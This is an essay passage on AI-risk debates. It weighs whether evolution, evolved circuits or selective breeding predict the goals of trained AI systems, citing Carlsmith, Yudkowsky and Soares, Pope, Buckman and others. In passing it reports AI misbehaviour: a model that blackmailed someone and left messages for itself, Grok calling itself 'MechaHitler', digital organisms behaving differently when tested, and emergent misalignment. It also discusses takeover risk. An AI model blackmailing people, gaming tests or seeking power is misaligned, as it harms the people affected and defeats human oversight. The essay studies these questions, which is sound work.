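Artificial and human minds both have to deal with the same world. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith suggests that finding familiar concepts in AI systems is less surprising if those concepts mark natural divisions that help anyone understand the world. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, trace love, friendship and honesty to the particular circumstances of human ancestors. The shared world is therefore a better reason to expect AI systems to have familiar concepts than to expect them to have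 familiar goals.

### Strange means and strange goals

The circuits are weakest as evidence about goals, because neither circuit acquired an aim that its score did not reward. Thompson's tone detector worked by strange means but did exactly what he had asked. Bird and Layzell's evolved radio was not what they had wanted, but it resulted from a scoring formula that anyone can read.

Carlsmith separates how an AI system works from how it behaves. He asks whether its behaviour as a whole departs from what a person might do and, for safety, whether it departs catastrophically on the inputs the system actually receives. He argues that a complex tangle of rules of thumb doesn't establish such a departure, because human behaviour comes from one too, and neither does machinery that works differently from ours. Image classifiers, for instance, can fail on doctored pictures that would not fool a person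 and still be reliable enough to use. The tone detector is a good example of unfamiliar machinery that behaves reliably, since it responded correctly to a wide range of frequencies that it was never given during evolution.

But how a system works can determine what it does when conditions change. The detector's output shifted with temperature, and when Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the circuit that had been best did worse than a close relative. Circuits from the same population, selected by the same score, differed in ways that had not shown up in their original surroundings.

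Some participants think the case for strange minds should rest on this general point. A comment on *The evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes it without using biology. If somebody optimises a thing with very many adjustable parts until it scores well, they can't tell from the score how it succeeds, so they cannot make strong inferences about its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. The post accepts that a process which selects by some criterion can produce a thing whose goal is not to satisfy that criterion, but it holds that evolution supports little beyond this existence claim.

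Rob Bensinger, who defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wants a stronger conclusion. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he uses human evolution only to illustrate that the link between a training target and the final goals of a much smarter mind is "complex and contingent by default". He then restates the case without evolution:

- Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that balance at success in training.
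- Present AI systems show many signs of such forces.
- Developers patch the symptoms without finding the causes. They painstakingly keep a model on the rails, for example, only for it to go off them when users switch to Portuguese.

The word "tends" makes this a claim about frequency, and Bensinger's evidence for it comes from neural networks, so the argument no longer relies on the evolved circuits.

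The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose review of the book prompted Bensinger's post, replied in the comments that none of this shows that an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on what one counts. Both he and Bensinger take seriously the possibility that AI systems will have goals their makers did not intend. They disagree about how likely this is to end in disaster, and a handful of strange circuits is not enough evidence to settle that.

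Carlsmith shares some of the pessimists' expectations. He thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current AI systems would look very strange if anyone understood them properly, and that this could remain true of more powerful systems. He distinguishes, however, a system that pursues its own long-term aims as hard as it can from one that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power. Slightly wrong goals could be disastrous in the first, but odd motives need not make the second dangerous, provided they still lead it to refuse in practice. He admits that alien motives would make it harder to predict when a refusal will hold, and that relying on such refusals in machines smarter than people seems "extremely dangerous".

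### Human evolution as a model of training

Since 2023 much of the dispute has been about human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning that an AI system trained for one thing may come to want another. Critics reply that evolution and the training of neural networks are different kinds of search.

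*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes this case in detail. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods used to align its goals stop working. People who expect it often point to the sudden rise of human civilisation. Pope attributes that rise to human evolution working on two levels. Selection changes genes slightly once a generation, while each brain learns throughout its life, and death destroys most of what it has learned.

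He roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them for each step of selection. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, human knowledge would still grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add to it. On this account, the jump came from removing an enormous waste of learning, which AI developers already avoid by training one large network directly.

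Pope also thinks the two levels explain why human desires diverged from reproductive success. He argues that to repeat evolution's result, developers would have to create an inner learner whose goals take no account of human values, give it billions of times more computing power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a car maker fitting landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn nothing from the explosions. He still thinks AI progress could become very fast for reasons unrelated to human evolution, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

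This objection does not apply to the evolved circuits. The 1,800 bits of Thompson's genotype directly specified his tone detector, which learned nothing afterwards. Gradient descent also sets a network's weights directly, so in this respect the detector is a better model of a trained network than a human is. But with no inner learner, the detector had nothing like human desires, so it cannot replace human evolution as evidence about goals.

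Later AI systems complicate Pope's view. Some now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one reader of the debate asked whether this brings back a search on two levels. Another reader expected Pope to object that such a model doesn't start from nothing, because it already contains a representation of human values.

Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the comparison mathematically. Under a handful of assumptions, he says, the limit of evolution is gradient descent. A short calculation shows why. Let w be the list of numbers that describe a design and f(w) its fitness. Each offspring adds a small random change to every number, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and leaves descendants in proportion to its fitness. For small changes, fitness varies almost in a straight line, and the average change among the descendants is

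average change in w ≈ σ² × ∇f(w) / f(w)

where ∇f(w), the gradient, lists how much fitness would rise for a small increase in each number. The population therefore moves, on average, in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Gradient descent calculates that direction outright, which Buckman calls vastly more efficient than selection.

The circuit experiments were far from the conditions this calculation assumes. Thompson's bits could only flip between 0 and 1, and he tested 50 candidates per generation, too few for a reliable average. The Avida lineage that evolved the hardest logic function took a harmful step, which following the slope would not produce. Even where the equivalence holds, it describes only how a search moves, and the scores and starting points can still differ. Buckman calls his analogy imperfect and expects something better to replace it eventually.

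Searches also differ in how much information they can store. The human genome has to produce the whole brain from about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a model, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

Both sides use the difference between selection and gradient descent in their arguments. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that selection controls behaviour only coarsely, through genes, while gradient descent controls it in fine detail. They think gradient descent is closer to human learning, in which upbringing has predictable effects. For example, someone who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. They wrote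 the essay for Mechanize, an AI company they founded, in response to critics who say their work will destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that selection strongly favours simple solutions because a genome can hold little information. Genes could not hold a complete guide to lying, so making people care about friends and honesty was a simple way to make them look trustworthy. Gradient descent can instil an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can make a system look friendly without making it care.

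This is a conjecture about what networks do with their spare capacity, and the size of a genotype does not settle it. Ofria's digital organisms were short programs, yet they evolved to behave differently when tested, so even a small genotype can produce misleading behavior. Researchers would have to examine trained networks to learn whether a large one makes such behavior more likely.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares training a model to breeding dogs from wolves. Developers choose the text and tasks a model meets and the behaviour that earns a reward, much as people chose which wolves to breed. Over about ten thousand years, dogs became calmer than wolves and more responsive to human faces, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The post concedes that a superintelligent dog might still want a world full of ideal owners,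 with no place for actual people.

Lehman and colleagues compared using a fitness function to breeding horses. By that comparison, Thompson's and Sims's experiments resemble AI training more closely than human evolution does, because a person chose the score and the surroundings in each experiment. The experiments also show that selecting for a score can produce results that person didn't intend. Ellefsen's foraging networks, which learned to eat every other object, are another example.

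### Training on human text

Thompson's run began with 50 random strings and a score that had nothing to do with people, whereas a language model starts its training by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith thinks this makes the model more likely to have human-like motives. Natural selection could not have aimed people's motives directly at reproductive fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. AI systems need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on so that later training can attach their behaviour to them.

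Carlsmith grants that a system can know what honesty is without caring about it. Researchers who look inside AI models often find concepts that people recognise, but he warns of serious selection effects in this evidence. The bias is probably the opposite of the one in the 2018 collection of surprises, because researchers can most easily report the parts of a network that make sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people doesn't require being like them. They compare a language model to a mind shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between two creatures alien to it. The mind could learn what those creatures say when drunk without ever being drunk, and could imitate friendliness without being friendly.

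They also offer a "wild guess" about how such models work. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four operations in each, so it performs at most about 500 steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. They therefore suspect that it consists mostly of a vast number of fairly shallow memorised patterns, in a way unlike anything in biology. If they are right, training on human text can produce a mind that works strangely even though its conversation sounds familiar. They limit the guess to models from 2024 and say that those from 2025 already seemed less shallow.

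The two sides also disagree about how to interpret what AI systems have done. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of bad behaviour that they think "alien drives" would explain. In one, a model blackmailed somebody and left messages for itself, and in another, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. One reader of their essay called the question of alienness a red herring, because people's preferences differ too, so an AI system could have quite human ones and still be dangerous.

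Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendly conversation as poor evidence of friendly motives, because companies train their models to produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour in this way. A co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the absence of evidence as a sign of deceit. But we judge a human co-worker's motives partly by assuming that they are built as we are, and the two sides dispute whether that assumption holds for AI systems. Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that AI systems are hard to make safe should also take into account the many cases in which they behave well.

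Other writers would drop the analogies altogether. *The evolution argument sucks* compares them to predicting the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars when detailed information about that war is available. It argues that analogies with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now directly observe how trained systems behave in new conditions. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between Doomimir and Simplicia, Simplicia makes the same complaint, objecting to dismissing a technical problem by comparison with evolution, "which is just not the same thing as ML training".

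AI systems still look somewhat strange when studied directly. The post on selective breeding is hopeful about training, but it calls the results "weird" and without full precedent. Its main example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes its conduct much more widely. People's personalities and values do not usually change so much after a few recent rewards. The post suggests that the effect may come from the way gradient descent updates a network. If so, the strangeness is specific to this training method, and studying evolved circuits would not have revealed it.
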